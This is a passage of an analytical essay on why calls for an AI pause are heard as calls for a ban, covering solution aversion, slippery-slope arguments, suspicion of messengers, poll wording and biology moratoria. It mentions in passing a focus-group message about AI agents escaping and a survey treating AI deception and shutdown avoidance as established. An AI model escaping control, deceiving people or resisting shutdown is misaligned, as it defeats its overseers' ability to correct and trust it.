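Solution aversion suggests what might happen once a listener expects a ban, though it does not explain why he expects one. Suppose an investor assumes that if AI is as dangerous as people say, governments will have to ban his company's product. He then has a motive to think AI is less dangerous than that. His doubts will look like a disagreement about the evidence, so the person who warned him will probably reply with more evidence of danger, which may only make a ban seem more likely. Telling him that she wants an audit, not a ban, might do more to change his mind.

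Bostrom worried about something similar among AI developers. In *Letter from Utopia*, an earlier interview, he imagined them feeling painted as villains, closing ranks and denying any risk "so as not to give ammunition to the fear-mongers". He said this had not happened. His 2026 paper raises it again as one way that campaigning for a pause might backfire. However, developers who deny a risk in public to protect themselves may still believe in it, whereas Campbell and Kay measured what people said they believed.

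None of this shows why a particular critic doubts the danger. In 2023, Andrew Ng doubted that AI could cause extinction and disliked the proposed pause, but he might have disliked the pause because he doubted the danger, rather than the reverse.

Tests so far don't settle whether solution aversion affects how people respond to messages about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. A case for "safety guardrails" worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. It began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described the escape of OpenAI's agents, and ended with future catastrophes. Solution aversion could help explain why it worked, since guardrails threaten fewer people than a ban does. But the firm hasn't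 described a test in which people heard the same dangers followed by a call for a ban.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them, and jobs and children were the strongest. The paper's own explanations, such as people's reluctance to think about death, fit this result better than the idea that talk of extinction made people think of a ban and recoil. Such solution aversion should mainly affect people who dislike the expected remedy, but existential risk came last in every demographic group.

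Researchers could test solution aversion directly by copying Campbell and Kay's design. Everyone would read the same warning about AI, then one proposal for either a ban, safety standards or more research, and then estimate how likely the danger is. If people who oppose bans gave lower estimates only when the proposal was a ban, they would be doubting the danger because they dislike the proposed solution.

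### Forecasting that a pause will last

Someone may know that an author wants a pause and still talk about a ban, because she expects the pause to turn into one. The law professor Eugene Volokh took this kind of argument seriously in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defined a slippery slope as any case where one decision, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision you oppose. The risk depends on whether later voters, judges and legislators will respect the line between the two decisions, not on whether someone can draw it clearly. So pointing to the words "six months" in a letter does not refute a critic who doubts that governments would stop at six months.

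Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation, and he describes several ways it could. Registration could make people see gun ownership as a privilege, give campaigners political momentum, or discourage people from buying guns until too few owners were left to resist. It could also make confiscation easier, because the government would know which houses to search, and it might give the government legal grounds to search them. Volokh finds only the last two fairly plausible in this case.

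An AI pause could also most plausibly lead to a permanent ban by making a ban cheaper. To verify a pause, governments might have to register chips, monitor data centres and train inspectors. Once they had paid for this, extending the pause would cost much less than starting it had. A long pause could also weaken resistance, as companies closed or moved into other work and fewer people had an interest in resuming AI development. But a restriction can also make further restrictions less likely. Volokh notes that gun registration might energise gun owners, and Bostrom warns that people might see an early pause as pointless and be less willing to pause again when it mattered.

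Whether the risk of a permanent ban is a good reason to oppose a pause depends on how bad one thinks a catastrophe would be. In the earlier example, at L = 15, building now is worth −0.6 and a ban is worth 0, so even a pause that was certain to become permanent would be better than building now. At L = 2, building now is worth 0.7, delay is worth 0.83 and a ban is still worth 0, so building now would be better if there were more than about a 16% chance that the delay would never end. Two people who agree that this chance is 20% could therefore still disagree about the pause without either having misheard the warning.

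Bostrom shared the critics' fear. In 2002 he had counted a permanent halt to technology as an existential catastrophe, and in November 2023 he told UnHerd that it would be tragic never to develop advanced AI. He had begun to worry that growing alarm might "overshoot" until AI was so stigmatised that nobody could say anything positive about it, and the world reached "a permafrost" in which nobody ever developed it. He thought this was unlikely, but less so than a year earlier. He said that people should become somewhat more concerned, and that their concern should then stop growing.

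He based the forecast partly on the trend. He said that if attitudes kept changing as fast as they had in the past year, there would be a kind of permanent ban after a few more years. So far this has not happened. Politicians have proposed bans, but AI development has sped up.

Some people misheard Bostrom's own warning. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, thezvi quotes a widely shared post announcing that Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk". The post had some basis, because Bostrom had said yes when the interviewer asked whether he regretted his focus on risk. But in his next answer he said that AI was more dangerous than most people had realised. Some readers took his worry about giving up AI for ever as a retraction of his earlier warnings, much as listeners can take a request for a pause as a call to give up AI.

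Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Bostrom that overreaction was a real danger but underreaction was far more likely. He also quoted an earlier post in which he wrote that the institute's leaders would consider it the worst catastrophe in history if humanity never built human-level AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, who lead the calls for a ban, therefore come from an institute whose leaders fear a permanent ban.

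Bostrom's 2026 paper explains how a short moratorium might become a "de facto permaban". A swimmer at the edge of cold water may sincerely intend to go in but keep deciding to wait a little longer. Governments could likewise extend a pause each time its end approached. This could happen even if everyone involved were consistent. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait a few decades, they will prefer to wait, and after those decades other healthy people will have replaced them.

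How likely a pause is to become permanent depends on its type, so critics who predict that a pause will never end should say which type they mean. A leading company that stops to do safety work can wait only until a rival catches up, so its pause tends to end on its own. A worldwide prohibition has no such limit because it leaves no rival free to continue, and Bostrom thinks it is more likely to become permanent. He also expects a government moratorium to last longer if it results from general hostility to AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

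Evidence for any particular slippery slope is hard to get. Volokh wanted to include case studies but found it very difficult to show that one law had caused another. England, New York City and Australia all confiscated some guns after registering them, but they might have done so anyway. The prediction that an AI pause would become permanent is hard to support for the same reason, and there has not yet been an industry-wide pause to observe.

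The fear can have effects even if it is mistaken. Volokh points out that a measure most people consider beneficial may fail because some potential supporters fear what would come next. *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that a compromise that pairs the measure with something the other side wants can sometimes prevent this. For AI, legislators might combine a limited pause on the largest training runs with quicker approval for narrow medical systems, so that neither side could treat the law as a first victory.

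### Suspecting the messenger

Volokh also argues that people who lack the time to study every proposal may reasonably start out opposed to small measures from groups that also support larger ones. This rule of thumb clearly applies to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for research, a pause and a prohibition. People who apply it will probably talk about the milder requests as if they were steps towards the prohibition, even though they have not misread those requests.

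Opponents of regulation have a further reason to talk about bans. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but preferred standards to an outright ban by 66% to 21%. Someone who opposes all rules is therefore in a much stronger position arguing against a ban than against standards. If people think moderates and radicals want the same thing, moderates may also lose any advantage they get from a radical flank. This doesn't show that any particular opponent exaggerates on purpose, and people who want a ban can also benefit from blurring the difference.

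In the column *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, Bret Swanson (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, groups together proposals that differ in what they would restrict. He calls New York's moratorium on data centres the latest in "a flurry of misguided regulatory ideas", which also includes the international regulator that Demis Hassabis proposed and a letter in which 200 economists and AI leaders asked for "guardrails" against job losses. The moratorium stops companies from building something, but a regulator or a guardrail need not. Swanson may sincerely oppose all three, and he has a point that the letter left the guardrails undefined. But a reader could easily conclude that everyone on his list wants to stop AI.

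Swanson also accuses Anthropic and "the AI safety community" of wanting regulatory capture, in which companies turn their industry's rules to their own advantage. For example, a large company might support expensive safety tests because its smaller rivals cannot afford them.

The best-known accusation of this kind came in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark wrote he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory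 frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

The passages quoted in eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* contain no request for a ban or any particular law. Clark wanted people to stop pretending that AI could not threaten humanity, so they could work out how to "tame it and live together". Sacks thought that Anthropic wanted rules that would burden other companies, but he did not accuse Clark of wanting to end AI. Suspicious listeners may therefore infer that the warner wants to restrict only its competitors. Critics feared the same thing when they suspected Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models.

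Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Their denials are weak evidence, since a company seeking an advantage would deny it too.

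Anthropic does have an interest in rules that only large companies can afford to follow. But warnings can also hurt the company that gives them. Swanson himself writes that the White House believed Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model and then blocked Fable, a supposedly safer version, over the company's protests. This does not disprove the accusation, since Anthropic might have wanted regulation and got the wrong kind, but it makes the strategy look less clever than Sacks suggested.

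Suspicion also comes from people who do not want fewer rules. *Measuring the Machine* recounts that in 2023 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement "openly regulatory interference". Many other researchers in AI ethics were angry about that year's letters.

These examples show that people distrust the messengers, but not that distrust makes a request sound bigger. Researchers could test whether it does by showing people the same warning attributed to different speakers, such as a company's chief executive, a professor with no investments in AI and a campaigner who has called for a ban. If readers thought the campaigner wanted all AI stopped and the executive wanted only his rivals stopped, the difference would come from the speaker's name.

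## Do surveys separate slowing, pausing and banning?

Most Americans can distinguish between slowing AI down and stopping it, and when pollsters offer both, more choose slowing down. But when pollsters ask only whether to pause AI, about two thirds say yes, probably including many who would have preferred something milder. Campaigners and journalists can therefore find a poll to support almost any account of what the public wants.

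### A pause on its own

*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a Verasight poll of 1,509 American adults, taken between 30 July and 4 August 2025. The pollsters asked whether people were for or against "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until stronger regulations were in place. 67% were in favour (36% strongly), 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. The pollsters said that "some experts" had proposed the pause but didn't mention that others objected, which may have raised support a little.

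The Future of Life Institute got a similar figure from a poll of 2,000 adults that Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute had a stake in the result because it was about to publish its call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. But 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and about as many wanted regulation like that of medicines.

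People rated these approaches one at a time. Since 73% and 64% add up to 137%, at least 37% of them must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause. Someone could consistently support both, either by wanting a pause now and slow development afterwards or by thinking either would be better than the present. Others may have agreed with almost anything. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that among the people who knew least about AI's abilities, a pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% supported unrestricted development.

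### Slowing and stopping on the same list

A year later, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked people which of four options for what American AI companies should do came closest to their own view. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, has a similar finding in its headline, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

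Politico also polled more than 2,000 adults that September. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 48% agreed AI was now advanced enough that development should pause. The opposing position was to continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, but Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40%. The question had no obvious option for people who wanted slower development.

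| Poll | The choice | Share for a pause or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, summer 2025 | For or against a temporary pause until there are stronger regulations | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | For or against an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause, or continue for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other options | 30% |

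The same opinions could produce all four results. Suppose that out of 100 people, 30 most want a stop, 47 most want a slowdown, and 23 want neither. If the only question is whether to pause, all 30 in the first group say yes. Some of the 47 also say yes, because a pause is closer to what they want than no change. If 35 of them do, 65% support a pause. If the question also mentions the benefits of carrying on, perhaps only 18 of the 47 choose a pause, and support is 48% even though nobody's opinion has changed.

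The options may not explain the whole difference, though. "Stop" sounds harsher than "pause", the pollsters described the AI in question differently, and the first two polls are a year older than the others. A better test would randomly assign people to a yes-or-no question or a list of options, and describe the pause the same way in both. Until someone does that, the 37-point gap between Verasight's result and Quinnipiac's is only a rough guide to how much the options matter.

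Even the 30% who chose to stop were not asking for a permanent ban, since the option included a condition for ending the stop. The condition was fairly mild because it required only an evaluation of a system's safety, which is easier than proving the system safe and might even show that it isn't.

### When the only choices are slow and fast

Some pollsters don't offer stopping as an option. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to take their time and avoid errors, even if breakthroughs came later, while 23% wanted them to go quickly and accept some mistakes. Few people like mistakes, so this wording favours the slow answer. But the split was nearly the same when another poll included the usual objection to caution. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that about 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred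 rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

A question like this puts people who want a ban in the same group as people who want a few more months of testing. In Quinnipiac's poll, the shares who wanted to stop and to slow down also add up to 77%. The match with Axios's figure is partly luck, but it suggests that a large minority of those who say "slowly" would stop if they could.

Questions about whether AI is moving too fast have the same weakness, because people who answer them judge the present pace without saying what anyone should do about it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults taken on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% said it was too slow. Republicans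 were less worried than Democrats, but 54% of them said "too quickly". A May poll by The Economist and the pollster YouGov put the overall share at 71%, according to *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026).

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares two 2023 polls that illustrate the difference between judging the pace of AI development and choosing a remedy. In the AIMS survey, a regular study of American attitudes to AI, 49% thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safeguards, 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. The institute's result is 23 points higher, though people who answered "fine" in the AIMS survey may not have wanted to slow AI down.

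Questions about regulation don't separate the options either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Someone who wants AI companies to publish their safety tests could give the same answers to both questions as someone who wants the companies' laboratories closed.

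Safety rules were more popular than either slowing down or stopping. Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. It also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Nearly three times as many people supported these standards as chose to stop development, although a standard that no company could meet would also stop it.

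### "Never" and "not until it is safe"

One question in the Future of Life Institute's poll separates a permanent ban from a conditional one, and it's more useful than the figures the institute advertised. Bryson Gillette described two kinds of AI. "Expert-level" AI would work independently and match skilled people at many tasks, such as running a research project or treating patients. "Superhuman" AI would greatly exceed the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks, which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. People then chose how each should be developed, if at all.

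| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| A middle position, which the pollsters called "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

People separated the two kinds of ban, and far more of them wanted a permanent ban on superhuman AI than on expert-level AI. In the earlier question, 64% supported an immediate pause, but fewer than half that many chose "never" for superhuman AI, so not everyone who supported a pause wanted to give it up for good.

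The institute combined the first two rows in its publicity. One of its highlights states correctly that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not until it is proven safe. Further down, the institute reports "a strong consensus" for waiting until scientists agree, follows this with the 64% figure, and then adds "or should never be developed at all". A quick reader would think that 64% accepted the release condition, but 34% did, and nearly as many would keep the ban even if the condition were met. An opponent could mislead people just as easily with the same table by announcing that 70% of Americans refused to rule out superhuman AI.

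The descriptions may have affected the answers too. Before giving their opinions of superhuman AI, people read that many researchers expected it to follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that supporters promised enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, and they rated a list of benefits and a list of risks that included extinction. This introduction is more balanced than Verasight's, but someone who has just thought about extinction may be more cautious than someone who hasn't.

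The institute also reported that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Among the most knowledgeable group, 72% took one of the two most cautious positions on superhuman AI, against 49% of the least knowledgeable. But the knowledge test included questions about whether AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down, and counted "yes" as correct. People who follow warnings about AI are more likely to know this, so the test partly measures whether they have heard the warnings. Among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced, an unusually high 46% favoured unrestricted development.

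### Forbidding and not allowing

Changing one word in a survey question can change the result even when the policy stays nearly the same. In an experiment Donald Rugg reported in 1941, interviewers asked comparable groups of Americans two versions of a question. One group heard, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and 62% said no. The other group heard "forbid" instead of "allow", and 46% said yes. Not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, yet the two answers differed by 16 percentage points, or about 21 among people who had an opinion.

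In the 1980s, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz suggested that this happens because people without strong views tend to answer no to both versions. Forbidding and allowing both sound like definite acts, and these people don't want to forbid the speech or endorse it. Bregje Holleman's 1999 meta-analysis of the many later experiments confirmed that the effect exists on average but found that its size varied a lot between experiments.

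"Ban" is a word like "forbid", so fewer people should agree that the government ought to ban superintelligence than that it ought not to permit it. If Hippler and Schwarz are right, the gap could be large, because many people have only a vague opinion about a machine that doesn't exist yet. "Do not permit superintelligence until it is safe" should do better still. But that sentence differs from "ban superintelligence" in two ways, since it has a softer verb and a release condition. To find out which matters more, researchers would need four versions:

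- Ban superintelligence.
- Ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.
- Do not permit superintelligence.
- Do not permit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

If support depends mostly on the condition, people are responding to the policy, but if it depends mostly on the verb, much of the apparent opposition to bans is opposition to the word "ban". When a reporter shortens "should not permit" to "ban", the meaning stays the same, but some readers who would have accepted the original will reject the shorter version.

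### Fear of AI and the wish to stop it

Many people who fear AI do not conclude that it should be stopped. Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 30% wanted to stop it, so at least 43% were concerned but did not choose to stop. In Politico's poll, about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and at least a sixth of the public saw that chance but did not choose a pause.

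Many people also seem to believe the warnings without trusting the people who give them. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in a Politico poll, only 26% said these leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. This suspicion is common among commentators but much less common among the public.

The respondents were all describing their own preferences. A voter who wants only a slowdown may still believe that Geoffrey Hinton or Dario Amodei wants AI banned, and none of the polls discussed here measured this belief.

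Experiments on AI warnings have the same gap. The largest is Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw headlines about catastrophic dangers from AI, its present harms, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. However, Hoes and Gilardi measured worry and did not ask participants what they thought anyone was requesting.

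Researchers could easily fill this gap by reusing Quinnipiac's four options. Participants would read a warning, choose the option they prefer, and then choose the one they think the warning's author prefers. If a warning asks for a slowdown and many participants think its author wants a stop, those participants have misunderstood it, whatever they want themselves.

### Did voters in November want to pause AI?

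On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and the industry lost 40 of them. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded a non-profit that warns the public about AI, argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that these voters "want a pause on AI development itself". He also points to the race for governor of Texas, in which Gina Hinojosa defeated Greg Abbott after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on building data centres.

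The votes alone can't support this. A resident who fears extinction and one who fears a higher electricity bill would both vote against a data centre, and the count doesn't distinguish them. An election for governor is even harder to interpret, because voters choose a candidate for many reasons.

Opponents' public reasons were mostly local. Capital B, a news organisation, reported that month in *Revolting Against Data Centers* that they cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. All three would apply equally to a data centre that wasn't used for AI. But the people reporters quote may not be typical voters, and campaigners in a local dispute have good reason to talk about local harm even if they also dislike AI. This evidence therefore weakens Krueger's claim but doesn't refute it.

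Krueger's better evidence comes from polls. He writes that Americans "of all political stripes" favour a pause and links to two polls, one of them Politico's. That poll shows that support for a pause was common before the election, but among Trump voters it led by only four points and fell short of a majority. If Quinnipiac's question is a better guide, only 30% of adults wanted to stop, and even if all of them had voted against data centres, they would have needed many others who opposed the centres for different reasons. Krueger wants an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium", which goes further than a pause, and people who favoured a pause may not want it.

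The AI Policy Institute's June poll is more relevant, because it varied the rules for AI while keeping the data centre the same. Support for banning a local data centre was 19 points lower when the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards than when it was one with no AI-specific rules. So for perhaps a fifth of voters, opposition to the building depended on how the government regulates AI. This supports Krueger's more modest claim that voters were not *only* objecting to power bills and new buildings. It doesn't support the claim that they wanted a pause, because safeguards satisfied those voters. Another 38% preferred the ban even with safeguards on offer, and we can't tell why from this question.

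Pollsters could test the claim by first asking people who voted against a data centre to give their main reason in their own words. They could then ask half of these voters whether they would accept a data centre that pays for its own power and water, and the other half whether they would accept one that will never train AI models. If most accepted the first, the vote was about bills and water, and if most accepted the second, Krueger was largely right.

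Krueger also concedes that a moratorium on new data centres would not be enough to pause AI. He and 26 other researchers propose that manufacturers stop making the chips companies use to train AI, and make chips that can only run approved models. He calls this a "hardwired" pause, and people could go on using AI under it. But in the same article he writes, "I'm convinced we can stop AI", and a reader who remembers only that sentence would think he wants to take away the AI people already use.

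## How were calls for a moratorium heard in biology?

Biologists have asked for a halt to narrow parts of their own research, and reporters have described these requests as bans, so the confusion is not unique to AI. It did less harm in biology because most of the people who had to comply read the original text and could tell which experiments it covered.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that a colleague telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a much easier way to splice genes. Worried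 scientists wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for advice.

The result was a one-page letter in *Science* in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). In it, the signers asked scientists everywhere to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signers wanted researchers to think carefully before splicing other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. Cohen and Boyer, who were among the scientists with the most to gain from carrying on, both signed.

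Berg's group set no end date for the deferral, which would last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or had adequate methods of stopping the new molecules from spreading. This condition was much easier to meet than "until proven safe", because better containment would be enough even if nobody yet knew how dangerous the molecules were. The group also called for an international meeting early the next year, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, to have a committee write guidelines. Readers could therefore see when people would next discuss the restriction and who might replace it with rules.

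The words "moratorium" and "ban" do not appear in the letter, but reporters soon used them. Science News' *Geneticists and Gene Transplants* (1974) carried the headline "A Historic Call for a Ban on Research". The BBC more carefully referred to a "world ban of certain genetic experiments", according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025). Time's *DOOMSDAY* later described a "temporary ban on certain types" of experiment, which is harsher than the signers' language but accurate.

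Even friendly historians have described the request as broader than it was. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* praises the signers but describes "a moratorium on rDNA research", and Russo does the same in *Reconsidering Asilomar*. The article *Trust in Science* correctly reports a temporary ban on two types of experiment, then calls it a "blanket ban". As with the 2023 pause letter, people forgot what the restriction covered sooner than they forgot that it was temporary.

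Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, misunderstood the request even though he heard it read aloud. David Baltimore, a member of Berg's committee, read its statement at a symposium that summer, before publication, and Lewis left believing that biologists would set the whole splicing technique aside. A few hours later a committee member told him that they would not. In his *Letter from Andrew M. Lewis Jr to Paul Berg*, Lewis complained that the statement was misleading and asked for all work with spliced molecules in gut bacteria to stop until people with no stake in it had weighed the risks. Clearer wording would have corrected his mistake sooner, but he would still have thought the request too weak.

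Some Europeans suspected a trick. Cassata and de Chadarevian quote the molecular biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague say that the Americans were setting up "a closed shop", collecting the first results themselves and then keeping others out with a moratorium. Critics later said much the same about Musk and Anthropic. The suspicion was not absurd, since Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques that November, while the deferral was in force (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). But the signers had stopped the same experiments as everyone else.

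Many scientists protested against the moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end it. The organisers described it in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) as a "pause in certain aspects of research". The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work could go ahead under strict precautions. Time reports that they kept the ban on the most worrying experiments.

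In July 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that matched precautions to risk. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers, and three levels of biological containment. The middle biological level required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who disobeyed. It could also amend the rules as evidence came in, and it relaxed them within a few years. Two decades after Asilomar, Berg (1995) wrote that researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

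The deferral is a clear counterexample to the prediction that temporary stops become permanent, since most of it ended within seven months. It is only one case, though, and the rules were easy to relax because the danger turned out to be small.

Calls for a much wider ban came mainly after Asilomar. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) describes a 1977 forum at which protesters took over the stage chanting "We shall not be cloned", although the research at issue concerned bacteria and viruses. At the same meeting, a new coalition that included two Nobel laureates argued for a worldwide ban on genetic engineering. Brandt traces the confusion to the 1960s, when prominent geneticists had talked publicly about cloning and redesigning people. Before Asilomar, a man in Wisconsin had written to ask Berg whether laboratories would soon be producing human beings. Berg answered, "Sorry,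 but these matters are not the subject of the conference", but the 1977 protesters still connected the research with human cloning.

### Heritable genome editing, 2019

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. The girls could pass the edits on to their own children. In March 2019, Lander, Baylis and colleagues, a group of 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries that included Berg, responded in *Nature* with *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. They wrote that by a moratorium "we do not mean a permanent ban".

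They proposed a fixed period, perhaps five years, in which no country would allow anyone to create a child from edited sperm, eggs or embryos. After that, each government would decide for itself, but would commit to approving a use only under certain conditions, such as giving public notice and establishing broad agreement in its society. The proposal did not cover edits to a patient's other cells, which children do not inherit. It also did not cover laboratory research that never leads to a pregnancy, as The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* points out.

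Reporters generally conveyed the denial, at least below the headlines. *New call to ban gene edited babies divides biologists* (2019) has "ban" in its title, but the text explains that the proposed ban was not meant to be permanent, had a suggested length of five years and exempted non-heritable editing. The Los Angeles Times (2019) also ruled out a permanent ban, but described "a temporary stop, with no firm expiration". Both accounts are defensible, because the five years were only a suggestion and the conditions would continue after them. Another headline, listed in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*, announced a demand for "a global BAN on human gene-editing", omitting both the time limit and the exemption for non-heritable editing.

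Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, endorsed the moratorium and said this was the US government's position. But BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that scientists were divided, and The Hastings Center names Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the CRISPR editing method, as a notable critic. Doudna wanted strict rules that would forbid the practice until scientists and society had settled the open questions. She disliked the word "moratorium" because to her it meant an indefinite stop with no route to responsible use. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit where He had spoken, led by David Baltimore, had also avoided the word. They called it irresponsible to proceed at present, but wanted scientists to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials.

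The two policies were close, since both barred anyone from making an edited baby for now but might allow it later. Doudna's objection hardly fits a text that suggests a five-year moratorium and sets out how a country could then proceed, so a plain denial did not rid the word "moratorium" of its associations, even for a leading expert. But the two sides did have a real difference. Because a "pathway" implies a destination, people who had not yet decided whether anyone should edit embryos could take the word to mean that scientists had already decided for them. Lander and his co-authors wanted to leave room for a country to say no permanently.

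Governments never adopted the global moratorium. Instead, the American science academies and Britain's Royal Society set up a commission, which concluded in 2020 that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could make precise changes reliably. Even then, the first uses should be limited to a few serious inherited diseases. In 2023 the organisers of a third summit still considered the practice unacceptable "at this time". Most scientists therefore did roughly what Lander's group had wanted, without calling it a moratorium.

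In May 2025, when the suggested five years would have been over, three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. There was no moratorium in force to extend, and the main technical reason for waiting still applied, so their call is weak evidence that every pause gets extended.

### Mirror life, 2024

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), written by 38 scientists, warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that most of its natural predators could not attack it. It might then spread through many ecosystems, killing people, animals and plants. Some of the 38, including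 Kate Adamala, had once hoped to build one, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They did not think built-in safeguards would be enough, since someone else could engineer them out. They recommended that authorities not permit research with this goal, that funders refuse to pay for it, and that nobody make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. This is close to what Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment, except that it would end if such evidence emerged. Joy's model in 2000 had been the abandonment of biological weapons, which already existed, whereas these scientists wanted to give something up at least a decade before anyone could make it.

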